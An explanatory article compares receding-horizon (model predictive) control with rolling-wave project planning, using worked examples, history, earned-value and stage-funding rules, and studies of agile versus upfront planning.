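# Receding-horizon control and rolling-wave planning as models of bounded execution

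## What are receding-horizon control and rolling-wave planning?

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control (MPC), steers a system by planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first part of the plan, measuring the result, and planning again from there. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces its spread from power plants and oil refineries to chemicals, food processing, cars and aerospace. Rolling-wave planning is a similar practice in organizations, where a team plans near-term work in detail, keeps later work in outline, and adds detail as each stage approaches. Both methods are for planners with too little time, computing power or foresight to work out the whole course in advance, who should act on only a short stretch of the plan before reassessing.

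### The loop

A driver in fog sees perhaps sixty metres of road. She picks a speed and a path for those sixty metres, drives ten of them, and then plans again for the sixty metres she can now see. The edge of her view stays sixty metres ahead however far she drives, which is why the horizon is called "receding".

An automatic controller does the same thing in a fixed order:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
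2. Predict, with a model, which states would follow from a candidate sequence of actions.
3. Find the sequence of N actions that costs least among those that break no constraint.
4. Carry out the first m actions.
5. Go back to the first step.

N is the optimization horizon, the number of steps the plan covers. The commitment length m is the number of steps the controller carries out before it observes and replans. A segment is the part of the plan carried out between two replannings. If the driver counts in steps of ten metres, her N is 6 and her m is 1. Control papers often call m the "control horizon", but the graduate textbook *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2020) uses that term for N. In its basic formulation, m is always 1. When planning is slow, m is larger. The Oxford lecture notes *C21 Model Predictive Control* (Cannon, 2023) describe controllers that replan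 only once every few model steps and follow the last plan in the meantime.

A constraint is a limit that the state or the actions must never break, such as the edge of the road. Cannon also mentions "soft" constraints, which a controller may violate if no other plan exists, but the word "constraint" on its own means the hard kind. A cost is something to keep low, such as fuel or travel time. A disturbance is any difference between what the model predicted and what happened, whether caused by ice on the road or a wrong figure for the brakes.

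### The optimization problem

Step 3 is the only one with much mathematics in it. Written out, close to the form that Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, uses for teaching, the problem is this:

```
choose        u(0), u(1), ..., u(N−1)

to minimize   ℓ(x(0),u(0)) + ... + ℓ(x(N−1),u(N−1)) + Vf(x(N))

subject to    x(0) = x
              x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))      for k = 0, ..., N−1
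              x(k) in X and u(k) in U     for k = 0, ..., N−1
              x(N) in Xf
```

The state x is everything about the system that matters for its future, such as the car's position and speed. The action u is what the controller can set, such as steering and throttle. The model f gives the next state from the current state and action, and textbooks abbreviate this as x+ = f(x,u). The counter k runs over the steps of the plan, so x(k) is the predicted state k steps from now, and x(0) must equal the state just measured.

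The stage cost ℓ penalizes each step, usually according to how far the state is from the target and how much effort the action takes. The terminal cost Vf is applied once, to the last predicted state, and represents everything that happens after the horizon. X is the set of permitted states, and U is the set of permitted actions. Every plan must end in the terminal safe set Xf, where a known rule can keep the system indefinitely without violating any constraint. This ensures recursive feasibility, which means that if an admissible plan exists now, one will exist at every later replanning.

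Rawlings and colleagues give an example simple enough to work by hand. The state x is a single number, and each action u adds to it (x+ = x + u). The action must lie between −1 and 1, and the target is zero. The stage cost is half of x² + u², the terminal cost is half of x², and the horizon N is 2. From x = 10, the best plan is to apply −1 twice, with predicted states 9 and 8. The controller applies the first −1, reaches 9 and solves the problem again. It keeps applying −1 until the state reaches 1.

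The best plan from 1 is −0.6 followed by −0.2, which would take the state to 0.4 and then 0.2. The controller applies −0.6 and reaches 0.4, as predicted, but the new plan from 0.4 starts with −0.24, which takes the state to 0.16. The plan changes without any disturbance because the second plan covers a step that the first did not, and with that step in the sum, a slightly stronger push lowers the total cost. So the path a system takes under receding-horizon control can differ from every plan the controller made, even with a perfect model. Cannon shows a case where the actual and predicted paths differ substantially, and adds that with well-designed cost and constraints the actual path is at least as good as the predicted one.

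### Blind plans and fixed rules

There are two obvious alternatives. Open-loop execution means making a complete plan at the start and carrying it out without taking new measurements. Closed-loop execution uses feedback, meaning that each action depends on a fresh measurement.

With a perfect model and a fixed end point, observing the state after each step doesn't improve the result. Rawlings and colleagues show this on the same one-number system, this time without the limit on the action and with three steps to go. The best plan is to subtract 8/13, then 3/13, then 1/13 of the starting value. Starting from 13, the actions are −8, −3 and −1, and the states are 5, 2 and 1. They get the same numbers when they compute the best action separately for every possible state at each step.

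Now suppose an unforeseen push adds 3 during the first step, so the state is 8 instead of 5. Blind execution still applies the planned −3 and −1 and ends at 4. A receding-horizon controller makes a new three-step plan from 8 and another from the state it reaches next, which brings it to about 3.1 after the second step and 1.2 after the third. Replanning is useful only because of disturbances like this and horizons too short to cover the whole task.

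The other alternative is a fixed rule, like a thermostat's, that reacts to the present state without looking ahead. Such rules take little computation and respond to disturbances, but they handle constraints poorly because they don't adjust for a limit until the system has reached it. Cannon gives an example in which the action may not exceed 1 in either direction. If the rule that would be optimal without the limit is clipped at the limit, the response is slow and oscillates. Making the rule gentle enough to stay within the limit without clipping removes the oscillation but makes the response very slow. Receding-horizon control with N = 16 handles the same limit optimally.

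A drawback of receding-horizon control is the computation it requires. Cannon puts a typical problem with ten decision variables and a hundred constraints at around 2 milliseconds on an ordinary processor if the model is linear. For a nonlinear problem with ten variables, balancing an inverted pendulum, he gives about 10 seconds, which is far too slow for a real pendulum. Execution is "bounded" in one sense because the planner has to finish before the system needs its next action.

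Receding-horizon control differs from fixed rules less than it seems to, because the optimization gives an action for each state and so defines a rule itself. In principle, someone could compute this rule in advance for all states. In the first example above, the rule is "apply −3x/5, clipped at −1 and 1". For larger systems, a table of the rule becomes impossible to store, since the number of separate regions in it grows exponentially with the number of state variables, the number of inputs and N, as Rawlings points out. The controller avoids the table by computing the action only for the current state.

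### Where the method came from

Propoi described a moving-horizon controller in 1963, and in 1967 Lee and Markus set out the full loop in a book on optimal control: measure, compute a plan very quickly, use its first portion for a short time, and measure again. Industry then made the method work in practice, and Qin and Badgwell give the economic reason. A process unit often earns most at a point where several constraints meet, and the standard control theory of the 1960s generally left constraints out. Holding a temperature steadier was worth little in itself, but it let operators move the target closer to the limit, where the unit earned more.

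Two groups developed forms of receding-horizon control separately. In France, Jacques Richalet's group developed a software package called IDCOM in 1973, and in 1976 and 1978 described its use on a refinery column, a steam generator and a PVC plant. In the United States, Charles Cutler outlined what became dynamic matrix control in a 1969 thesis proposal, reprinted in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025). By Cutler's account, he got the chance to test it in 1973, when a strike kept him locked in Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months and, as the unit's process manager, he didn't need anyone's permission. Skogestad (2025), in *Original work on DMC by Charlie Cutler*, thinks it unlikely that either man knew of the other's work before 1979.

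These early controllers had no proof that they would settle at their target, and optimizing over a finite horizon does not ensure that they will. Rawlings and colleagues date the first results for constrained nonlinear systems to the 1980s. Keerthi and Gilbert showed in 1988, for discrete-time models, that requiring every plan to end exactly at the target helps a controller settle there. Later authors replaced that requirement with a terminal cost and a terminal set, and a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert condensed the conditions into the form the textbook uses. *The Role of Theory in Control Practice* (2013), a set of lecture slides, lists easier software maintenance, guarantees by design, and "academic respectability" as the benefits to practitioners.

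### The same pattern with people as planners

In rolling-wave planning, a team building a hospital can schedule the excavation day by day while leaving the fitting-out of the wards, two years off, as a single line with a rough budget and a date. Project managers call such a line a planning package. As the fitting-out approaches, the team plans it in detail, using the drawings, prices and delays it knows about by then. The band of detailed planning moves forward through the project like a wave. The team plans by judgement, without the equations that a controller uses for its model and cost function.

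| | Receding-horizon control | Rolling-wave planning |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | An optimization program | The project team |
| What the plan fixes now | The first m actions | Tasks, dates and budget of the near stage |
| What it leaves open | The remaining N − m actions, which the program computes in full and then recomputes | Later stages, present only in outline |
| What triggers the next plan | The end of the segment, on a fixed clock | The approach of the next stage, or a review date |
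| Who must agree | Nobody at run time; engineers set the cost and constraints beforehand | The people who will do the work, and often a manager or client who pays for it |

The third row doesn't show an important difference between the two methods. A controller's plan is as precise at its last step as at its first, and no one is committed to the later steps. The later part of a project plan is vague about the work, yet it often includes a commitment, such as an opening date or a total price.

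### Execute, then ask again

The last row of the table matters most for the execute-then-reapprove cycle, in which an executor, such as a building contractor or an AI system, carries out one approved segment and needs a new approval before the next. For example, a software agent moving a company's records to a new database proposes to copy the customer table. Once a person approves, the agent copies the table, reports the result, proposes the next step, and waits for approval.

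A reapproval cycle resembles receding-horizon control with m equal to the length of the approved segment, except that a second party judges each plan. In receding-horizon control, the same optimizer computes every plan with the same model and cost function, and the next action is carried out without review. Qin and Badgwell describe refineries where a separate optimizer above the controller recalculates the best operating point every hour or every day. But that optimizer sets new targets and does not check each plan before the valves move.

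A reviewer can weigh outcomes differently from the executor, see less of the situation, take a day to answer, or refuse. The optimization problem above doesn't model any of this. Recursive feasibility, for instance, means that an admissible plan will exist at the next replanning, but a reviewer can still reject it. The system then stays wherever the last segment left it, which may be harmless for weeks if it is a database with one table copied, but a car that needs a new approval in the middle of a bend has only a few seconds.

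## How does an organization plan in waves?

A town council wants to replace the software that handles its building permits. It expects the work to take twelve months and cost $1.2 million. Nobody yet knows how many old records have errors or what the payment provider will require, so a day-by-day schedule for month eleven would be guesswork. *Rolling Wave Planning*, by the scheduling consultancy Mosaic Projects, illustrates the same point with two appointments. A job scheduled for 11:15 tomorrow will probably start at about that time, but an exact start time for a job two years away means nothing, because nobody knows who will do the work.

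### Work packages and planning packages

The team first breaks the whole job into a tree, which project managers call a work breakdown structure. The council's tree has four branches: design and a prototype ($240,000), the database and public website ($360,000), the payment link and staff screens ($360,000), and the transfer of old records with staff training ($240,000). Each branch is a control account, a point at which a manager compares the scope, cost and schedule of the work with what the team has done.

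Within each account, the team sorts work by how soon it starts. Near-term work is divided into work packages, each with its own tasks, people, dates and budget. According to GAO's *Rolling Wave Planning*, guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, these tasks typically last 4 to 8 weeks. The guidance also says that projects usually plan in detail 6 to 12 months ahead, though some do so only 2 or 3 months ahead. Later work stays in planning packages, each of which may cover several months of effort, all the work of one trade, or a whole future contract.

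A planning package still needs an estimated duration and links to the work before and after it. Without those links, the team couldn't calculate the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which determines the earliest possible finish. GAO advises splitting a planning package into smaller pieces if it lies near the critical path or carries a lot of risk. Planning packages have roughly the same role in a project as the terminal cost has in a controller.

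At set times, the team converts the next planning packages into work packages. GAO's *Continue EVM until the Program is Complete* describes a scheme that keeps six months of detailed work available at all times by converting another month of work each month. In receding-horizon control terms, the detailed horizon N is six months and the commitment length m is one month. GAO prefers to plan each wave up to a design review, test or other major milestone, because waves that follow the calendar may leave too little detail. It also warns against planning ill-defined work in detail so early that the team has to revise the plan constantly.

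The team also fixes some things for the whole project. The University of Waterloo's *Rolling Wave* advises setting milestones and assumptions from start to finish, so that stakeholders know what to expect. Budgets have a stricter rule on large US defence contracts. One of the 32 cost and schedule guidelines in the US Department of Defense's *Policy and Guidance* requires the budgets of the work packages and planning packages in a control account to add up to the account's budget.

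The baseline is the approved plan against which managers compare results, and the team can change it only through a formal procedure. So if the council's contractor plans the $360,000 database package in detail and the pieces come to $390,000, it can't simply write in the larger number. It has to find savings or ask for money from the management reserve, which management keeps outside the baseline for unforeseen work within the project's scope. The council has set aside $100,000 for this reserve, so its authorized total is $1.3 million.

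### Progressive elaboration

Rolling-wave planning is one form of a broader practice called progressive elaboration. The Project Management Institute's lexicon (PMI, 2024) defines progressive elaboration as adding detail to a project management plan, step by step, as more information and better estimates become available. The term also covers work outside the schedule, such as refining a rough cost estimate several times. Mosaic Projects distinguishes rolling-wave planning by its timing, because the team details the next few months at regular intervals instead of adding detail to the whole schedule at once. *Rolling Wave Planning for Fuzzy Projects* (Oltmann, 2025) includes a diagram of a project about 20 percent into its schedule, with the better-planned parts shaded darker to show that the level of detail increases with certainty.

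PMI's *PMBOK® Guide* (2025) is now in its eighth edition. The sixth edition explicitly called rolling-wave planning a form of progressive elaboration, and *Q & As for the PMBOK® Guide Sixth Edition* repeats its statement that the technique suits both agile and traditional "waterfall" projects. The online version of the current edition, PMI's *A Guide to the Project Management Body of Knowledge (PMBOK® Guide)* (2026), gives the full definitions of many terms in the sections on inputs, outputs, tools and techniques, not in the glossary. The technique remains in use, and Project Management Compass' *Inside PMBOK® 8*, a secondary account of the new edition, describes it as a well-known way to prepare a schedule progressively, even on projects that follow a traditional approach.

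### Where the practice came from

Nobody seems to know who coined "rolling wave", but Mosaic Projects traces the practice to the early 1960s. Raf Dua, who worked on scheduling systems at the British computer maker ICT, recalls that they could process about 4,000 activities. On major projects, ICT staff kept a coarse network for the whole job and filled in the next three months in detail every six weeks or so. They also collapsed finished tasks into a single entry that held the time and resources. Each roll moved four or five hundred tasks. Dua's account suggests that computing capacity was one reason for planning in waves, as it was for limiting the horizon in early control systems.

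In the United States, the military and its contractors used PERT/COST from June 1962. They had to plan each program fully at the summary level, and contractors added detail as they joined. Five years later the Department of Defense issued Instruction 7000.2, "Performance Measurement for Selected Acquisitions". According to DoD's *Cost/Schedule Status Report (C/SSR) Joint Guide* (1996), the department stopped imposing its own management systems on contractors and instead required their systems on major contracts to meet minimum criteria. The criteria rested on "earned value", which measures how much of the contracted work a contractor has done. The usual method had been to compare spending with the budget.

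The council's project shows the difference. Its contractor planned to finish work budgeted at $160,000 by the end of month 2. It has spent $155,000, so the project looks $5,000 under budget. But the work it has finished was budgeted at only $140,000, so the project is $20,000 behind schedule, measured in budgeted work, and $15,000 over cost.

The 32 guidelines now in use retain earned value and allow rolling-wave planning. A contractor may use planning packages and may also hold far-term budgets in higher-level accounts until it is time to allocate them.

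### The freeze period

Earned value works only if the baseline stays fixed. If the council's contractor could retroactively move $20,000 of unfinished work from month 2 to month 3, the schedule shortfall would disappear from the report even though nobody had done any more work.

DoD (2019), a guide to interpreting the 32 guidelines, therefore requires contractors to define a freeze period, during which they may change the baseline only for limited reasons, such as customer-approved contract changes, rate changes, and economic price adjustments. The length of the period depends on how the company plans and controls its contracts. Beyond the freeze period, a contractor may replan work within the contract, for instance because a technical approach has become unrealistic. It must control this replanning and must not use it to hide real variances or make up for poor initial planning.

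The rule is somewhat flexible. A contractor may move general support work out of the current period if nobody needs it yet and the contractor has spent nothing on it. A contractor may also reset its variances to zero in a "single point adjustment", which typically comes with a new plan for all the remaining work. DoD wants contractors to make these adjustments sparingly and to notify the contracting officer beforehand.

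The freeze mainly protects the record of performance. The team can still reorganize its week when it finds that a task will finish late. DoD also expects regular updates to the estimate at completion, which is the money spent so far plus the expected cost of the remaining work. The contractor therefore keeps a baseline that changes rarely and a forecast that changes often, and the customer learns from the gap between them. A frozen production schedule in a factory, by contrast, holds the work itself steady. A receding-horizon controller needs no performance baseline because nobody has to judge it against the plans it discards.

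### Funding one stage at a time

A contractor can convert planning packages into work packages every month without the customer approving each wave, as long as the work stays within the budget the customer approved at the start. To have a review that can end the project, an organization has to add what PMI calls a phase gate, where it decides whether to continue, continue with changes, or stop.

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California (USC), built a scheme around such reviews. His earlier spiral model organized software development in repeated rounds, and the greatest risks determined what to do next. In a report from a February 2000 workshop, Boehm compared the spiral model's way of committing funds to stud poker. A player puts in a little money, sees another card, and then decides whether to bet again or fold, instead of betting everything before seeing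 most of the cards.

The incremental commitment model grew out of this work. Boehm and Lane (2008), in *A Process Decision Table for Integrated Systems and Software Engineering*, date its first phased version to 2005 and say they developed it partly to clarify what the Department of Defense meant by "spiral development". A project explores the need, compares possible solutions, settles the architecture and plans, and then builds and operates the system in increments. At the end of each phase, the stakeholders review the evidence and decide how much more to commit.

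The diagram in *The Incremental Commitment Spiral Model* gives four possible findings about risk. If the risk is acceptable, the project moves to the next phase, and if it is negligible, the project may skip that phase. If the risk is high but the team can address it, the team keeps working in the current phase. If it is too high and the team can't address it, the stakeholders change the scope or stop the project.

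This makes it the closest organizational counterpart to the execute-then-reapprove cycle. Its reviews require developers to bring evidence that the next stage is feasible. *Applying the Incremental Commitment Model to Brownfield System Development*, which is about replacing or extending existing systems, contrasts such evidence with slides and design diagrams. According to 2009 slides from Boehm's center at USC, reviews are risk-prone when a date or an event triggers them, while evidence-based reviews on high-risk projects are well worth the extra engineering effort they require at the start. But the developers produce the evidence themselves, so it protects reviewers only as far as they can check it.

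Second, planning overlaps with execution. The National Academies' *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) explains that, in later increments, the project revises the requirements and plans for the next increment while the current one is in development. Reviewers can then have the next plan before the current work runs out.

The model is complicated enough that Boehm, Lane and Koolmanojwong (2009), in *A Risk-Driven Process Decision Table to Guide System Development Rigor*, identified twelve common risk patterns to help projects choose a suitable version. The USC (2008) slides give only thin evidence for the model. They report that 60 to 80 percent of the "Top-5" projects that *CrossTalk*, a defence software journal, chose between 2002 and 2005 used the model's principles. That figure covers only admired projects, so it can't show whether failed projects used them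 just as often.

### Approvals at months 0, 3 and 6

The council combines rolling-wave planning with stage funding. It divides the year into four three-month waves, one for each branch, and releases money for one wave at a time.

At month 0, the contractor presents a detailed plan for the first wave and an outline of the other three. *Rolling wave approach to project management* (Knutson, 1996) recommends this pairing and gives the example of a climber who has never seen the mountain. The climber can offer the sponsor a full plan for the first stage and a rough estimate of six to nine weeks, ten to twelve people and $50,000 plus 10 percent. Similarly, the council hears that similar projects have cost between $1 million and $1.6 million.

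By month 3, the first wave has cost $260,000, $20,000 over its budget. The prototype has also shown that some old permit numbers refer to two different buildings, so the database needs new identifiers. The database wave will therefore cost $390,000 instead of $360,000, and the council takes the extra $30,000 from the reserve.

That wave ends up costing $420,000. At month 6, the payment provider also demands a security audit, which raises the cost of the third wave from $360,000 to $430,000 and uses up the reserve.

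| | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work approved in detail | Design and prototype | Database and public website | Payment link and staff screens |
| Money released for it | $240,000 | $390,000 | $430,000 |
| Still in planning packages | $960,000 | $600,000 | $240,000 |
| Spent so far | $0 | $260,000 | $680,000 |
| Reserve left after approval | $100,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Expected total cost | $1.2 million | $1.25 million | $1.35 million |
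| Plausible range | $1–1.6 million | $1.15–1.5 million | $1.3–1.45 million |

The council knows more each time. The range narrows from $600,000 to $150,000, and half the system exists. Knutson expects projections of cost and deadline to become more realistic at each re-evaluation, and they do here. The projections also rise, which the method does not prevent.

Another weakness of the council's schedule is that each detailed plan ends exactly when its wave does, so N and m are both three months. If the council takes two weeks to decide, the contractor has no approved work for those two weeks. Under GAO's six-month scheme, the team would still have about five months of detailed work left each time it planned another month. The council could also keep some work in reserve by reviewing each plan a month early, but it would then decide with a month's less information.

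### Total cost and final scope

At month 6, the expected total is $50,000 above the $1.3 million that the council authorized. The budget rules reveal the overrun but can't reduce the cost of the work. The council can authorize more money, cut some of the work, or stop the project.

Suppose the finished system is worth $1.25 million to the town. At month 0, the project is expected to cost $1.2 million, so it is worth starting. Finishing would cost another $990,000 at month 3 and another $670,000 at month 6. Both are less than the system is worth, so continuing is the better choice each time. The town ends up paying $1.35 million, $100,000 more than the system is worth. Each approval was reasonable given what the council knew, because money already spent is gone whether or not the project continues. Stage funding limits the council's loss if it stops early, but not the total cost of a finished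 project.

If the council holds the total at $1.3 million, the scope has to shrink, perhaps by leaving the oldest permits on paper. Scope can also grow, and the University of Waterloo warns that this "scope creep" can prolong a project unless its managers keep checking the scope against the criteria for success.

According to Mosaic Projects, the major weakness of rolling-wave planning is that teams tend to add detail inside existing packages and keep the original order of the work without asking whether it still serves the goal. The council's contractor put the transfer of old records last in its month 0 outline. The duplicate permit numbers it found by month 3 were a good reason to start earlier, but a team that only fills in the next package would leave the transfer until month 10.

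## Do projects planned step by step turn out better than projects planned upfront?

In software, projects planned step by step have generally pleased customers more than projects planned upfront, and have done about as well on budget and schedule. For bridges, power stations and other large physical works, the best-known research favours long planning before construction starts. The evidence on both sides is weak in places, mostly because researchers tend to judge a project's success by asking the people who worked on it.

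Most of the software studies compare agile with traditional or "waterfall" development. A waterfall team settles what the product must do, then designs, builds and tests it in that order. An agile team works in short cycles, delivers working software often and expects the requirements to change along the way. Agile development goes further than rolling-wave planning because it requires frequent delivery. The council's contractor could plan every wave on time and still show residents nothing until month 12. But both approaches leave later work open until the team knows more, and most of the data come from agile projects.

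### Early versions of Internet software

Eisenhardt and Tabrizi (1995), in *Accelerating Adaptive Processes*, studied 72 product development projects in the computer industry and compared two ways to speed up development. The first treats development as a known series of steps and shortens or overlaps them. The second assumes that nobody knows the way in advance and relies on trying things out. Faster development was associated with repeated design iterations, extensive testing and frequent milestones. Overlapping the steps helped only in the mature parts of the industry, and more planning didn't help. These results are about speed, so they don't show whether the faster projects made better products.

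MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti (2001), in *Developing Products on "Internet Time"*, looked at quality instead, using data on 29 completed projects at 17 firms, including versions of the Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer browsers. Fourteen reviewers from trade journals and websites scored each product against its competitors at launch, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant parity. Project managers estimated what share of the final functionality existed when customers first saw a prototype, and when they first received a beta version, which is incomplete but works as a whole. The researchers used the share of functionality rather than the share of elapsed time because a project that ran late would otherwise seem to have reached these milestones early.

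The first beta contained 77 percent of the final functionality on average, with a range of 34 to 100 percent. Teams that had built less when customers first saw the product tended to end up with a better one. Adjusted for project size, this share alone accounted for more than a third of the variation in quality. Teams whose customers saw the product one standard deviation earlier than average scored about 0.3 points higher, in a sample whose scores ranged only from 3.5 to 5.5. Integrating the parts early inside the firm accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. MacCormack and his colleagues think the difference arose because firms understood software code fairly well but their customers' needs much less.

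These are large effects, but 29 projects is a small sample from one industry in its first years. All of the projects had reached the market, so the data can't show whether teams that worked this way abandoned more of their products. The study also didn't compare costs with budgets.

One firm volunteered two projects, one it considered successful and one it considered poorly executed. The first team had optimized its design at the start and kept to it, while the second had changed its specification continually as competitors launched new features. The reviewers scored the second product higher, and it had also used fewer resources for its complexity. In a survey, the firm's senior manager would have rated the two projects the other way around.

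### Changes of plan and changes of goal

The council's contractor changes the plan if it moves the payment screens from month 7 to month 8, whereas the council changes the goal if it decides that the system should handle business licences too. Dvir and Lechler (2004), in *Plans are nothing, changing plans is everything*, separated these two kinds of change in a sample of 448 projects and estimated how planning and each kind of change affected success, directly and through one another. Good planning helped, but the harm from goal changes almost cancelled the benefit. It is hard to tell from a survey like this whether the goal changes came before the trouble, because sponsors also change the goals of projects that are already in trouble.

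Other researchers have found that planning matters a good deal. *The importance of the planning phase to project success*, a review of earlier studies, found that planning was associated with about a third of the variation in success on average. Dvir, Raz and Shenhar, in *An empirical analysis of the relationship between project planning and project success*, examined more than a hundred Israeli defence research and development projects. Success was associated with the effort spent on defining requirements and writing technical specifications, but not with the use of management procedures. *What is really important for project success?* (2003) ranks a well-designed initiation phase as the most important factor, and reports that design changes during execution usually reduce customer satisfaction and contribute little to the product.

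That last finding is hard to reconcile with the Internet projects, many of which made major design changes late and still produced excellent products. *Scope Creep or Embrace Change?* (2018) tests whether the development method explains the difference. Seventy Norwegian project managers and developers each described their latest completed project with a budget above €100,000. A project counted as successful only if the respondent rated it successful on client benefits, technical quality, cost, time and work efficiency.

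| Share of requirements that changed | Agile projects rated successful | Non-agile projects rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 percent | 15 percent | 25 percent |
| More than 30 percent | 31 percent | 0 percent |

Changes were associated with success in agile projects and with failure in the others. But only four non-agile projects had many changes, and the rise from 15 to 31 percent among the agile projects is the difference between four successes in 26 projects and eight in 26. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

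The reasons for the changes may matter more than their number. Among agile projects with many changes, respondents rated 22 percent as problematic when the changes came from something the team had learned, 50 percent when they came from outside, and 60 percent when the team hadn't analysed the requirements properly at the start. These groups are small too, but the pattern is plausible, because agile planning is meant to let teams act on what they learn, whereas changes that follow poor analysis correct an earlier mistake.

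### Agile methods and project size

The largest of the surveys, Serrador and Pinto's *Does Agile work?* (2015), covers 1,002 projects in several industries and countries. According to a summary by the Association for Project Management, also titled *Does Agile work?*, the researchers recruited respondents through the Project Management Institute and LinkedIn groups. Each respondent described one more successful and one less successful project. The more a project had used agile methods, the better it had met its cost and time targets and, above all, the goals of customers and sponsors. Agile teams often planned as much at the start as other teams did, and kept planning throughout the project.

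Every respondent supplied a better and a worse project, so the sample can show which practices are associated with success but not how often agile projects succeed. The data also depend on what people remember about projects they already regard as good or bad.

*Agile, Traditional, and Hybrid Approaches to Project Success* (Social Science Space, 2023) summarizes a later survey by Gemino, Reich and Serrador of managers of 477 projects. About 15 percent of the projects were primarily agile, 33 percent were traditional, and the rest were hybrids, which combine practices from both. The three groups did not differ significantly on budget, schedule or scope. Agile and hybrid projects scored significantly higher on the satisfaction of sponsors, clients and the project team, even after the researchers controlled for clear goals, team experience and complexity. The sample included only about 70 agile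 projects, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference in cost. And because the measure includes the project team's satisfaction, some of the advantage may only reflect that people enjoy working this way.

Many researchers doubt that agile methods work at scale. *Acrobats and Safetynets* (2024) describes their successful use in large projects as an outstanding challenge. The little direct evidence on project size suggests otherwise. In March 2015, 101 participants at an Oslo seminar on managing software projects described their latest project, and just over a quarter of the projects had budgets above €10 million. On small projects, agile methods made little difference. Above €1 million, many agile projects were rated acceptable on cost, time and client benefits together, but none of the nine non-agile projects were. Nine is a small sample, though, and the companies that send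 people to such a seminar may be unusually good at agile development.

The Standish Group, a US consultancy whose CHAOS reports on software failure are widely quoted, published figures showing a similar pattern in 2016. Among the largest projects, 42 percent of waterfall projects and 23 percent of agile ones failed. Among the smallest, the failure rates were 11 and 4 percent.

### Problems with the success ratings

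Researchers have criticized the Standish figures for years. Standish traditionally counted a project as successful in its CHAOS reports if it finished on time and on budget with the functions planned at the start. In 2010, the Dutch researchers Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef pointed out that this definition measures how well a company estimates, and counts errors in only one direction. If the council had budgeted $2 million for its $1.35 million system, the project would have counted as a success, although the system would be no better and no cheaper. Standish later added satisfactory results to its definition, which makes its newer figures more useful but hard to compare with the older ones. Critics have also objected to Standish's survey methods.

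Academic surveys avoid some of these problems by asking for ratings, but the ratings depend on who gives them. At the Oslo seminar, clients rated 66 percent of their projects as acceptable, while providers rated only 46 percent as acceptable. Respondents also decide for themselves whether a project was agile. Someone who believes in agile methods can conclude that a failed project wasn't really agile, which by itself would raise the success rate of the projects still labeled agile.

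Nobody in these studies assigned methods to projects at random, and the projects differ. In the survey of 70 projects, 56 percent of the non-agile ones cost more than €1 million, against 38 percent of the agile ones. Large projects fail more often whatever the method, so part of the agile advantage could come from size. The bias can also run the other way, because teams may choose agile methods when the goal is unclear, which makes any project harder. According to APM's summary of their research, Sheffield and Lemétayer found that successful software projects match the degree of agility to the project and its surroundings. If most managers choose a suitable degree of agility, a comparison of averages will understate how much a poor choice hurts a project.

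### Overruns in large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects for a 2011 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The average cost overrun was 27 percent, but one project in six had extreme overruns, averaging 200 percent in cost and almost 70 percent in schedule. An organization that prepares only for the average overrun will be unprepared for these projects. Most of the 1,471 projects belonged to public agencies in the United States. The researchers compared costs with estimates but did not compare styles of planning.

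The extreme cases are an argument for reviews that can stop a project, like the council's at months 3 and 6.

Flyvbjerg draws a different lesson in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with the journalist Dan Gardner. He thinks large projects should be planned slowly and built quickly. Planning costs little compared with construction, and a mistake on a drawing is cheap to correct. Once construction starts, the workforce and equipment cost money every day, and the longer it takes, the greater the chance that prices will rise, a supplier will fail or an election will bring in a government that opposes the project. A team that starts building before it has solved the main problems will have to solve them when doing so is most expensive.

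This still leaves room for iteration. Flyvbjerg's examples of good planning include the film studio Pixar, which makes rough versions of a film again and again before animating the final one, and the architect Frank Gehry, who worked out buildings in detailed digital models. Both revise constantly at a stage when changes cost less.

He also recommends building from repeated modules. In his data, solar power projects exceed their budgets by about 1 percent on average and nuclear power stations by about 120 percent. A solar farm consists of thousands of nearly identical panels, so a crew gets faster as it goes, while each nuclear plant is close to a new design. The two also differ in regulation, safety requirements and building time, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. Overruns also depend on the original estimate, which was the problem with the Standish figures.

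Audits can rely on records instead of opinions, but an audit of one project can't show how the project would have gone with another method. In 2013, the UK's National Audit Office reported on the early problems of Universal Credit, a welfare payment system that the Department for Work and Pensions had tried to build with agile methods. The report leaves it unclear whether the problems came from agile development itself, the way the department used it, or the department's inexperience with it.

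### The cost of undoing a step

The findings on software and on large physical projects can both be right, because the two kinds of work differ in what a wrong step costs. Suppose a team is choosing a design that has a probability p of being wrong, and that undoing and redoing the work would cost R. The team can build first and find out, which costs pR on average. Or it can pay S for a study that catches a wrong design with probability q, and then build. The expected costs, leaving aside the building itself, are:

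```
build first:    p × R
study first:    S + p × (1 − q) × R

The study is worth its price when  p × q × R > S.
```

Suppose the council can't decide whether residents would rather look up permits by address or by permit number. Each design has an even chance of being wrong, a survey of residents costs $15,000 and would catch a mistake half the time, and rebuilding the page costs $20,000. Building first costs $10,000 on average and studying first costs $20,000, so the council should build the page and watch what residents do. If the decision were instead about the foundations of a bridge, which cost $2 million to redo, then with the same odds and a $15,000 study, building first would cost $1 million on average and studying first would cost $515,000. With these odds, the study pays for itself if redoing the work costs more than $60,000.

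The calculation assumes that a team finds its mistakes soon after it builds, which it can do only if it can test a part without the rest. One of the Internet firms gave customers a working product with a third of its functionality, and they could tell the firm what was wrong with it. A bridge can't be tested this way, because nobody can drive across it until it is finished. The team also has to learn something from the early work that is useful for the later work. Otherwise it gains nothing by leaving the later stages open and may as well plan them at the start.

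| Work | Undoing a step | Testing a part alone | What early work teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website for permits | Cheap, some days of programming | Easy, with one form and a few residents | What residents want, which is hard to learn by asking |
| Transfer of old permit records | Cheap at first, costly once staff have added to the new records | Easy, with a sample | Which errors the other records probably contain |
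| Solar farm | Moderate, one row of panels at a time | Easy, since each row produces power | How to install the next row faster |
| Suspension bridge | Very costly | Mostly impossible before the span is complete | Little that surveys and models can't show earlier |

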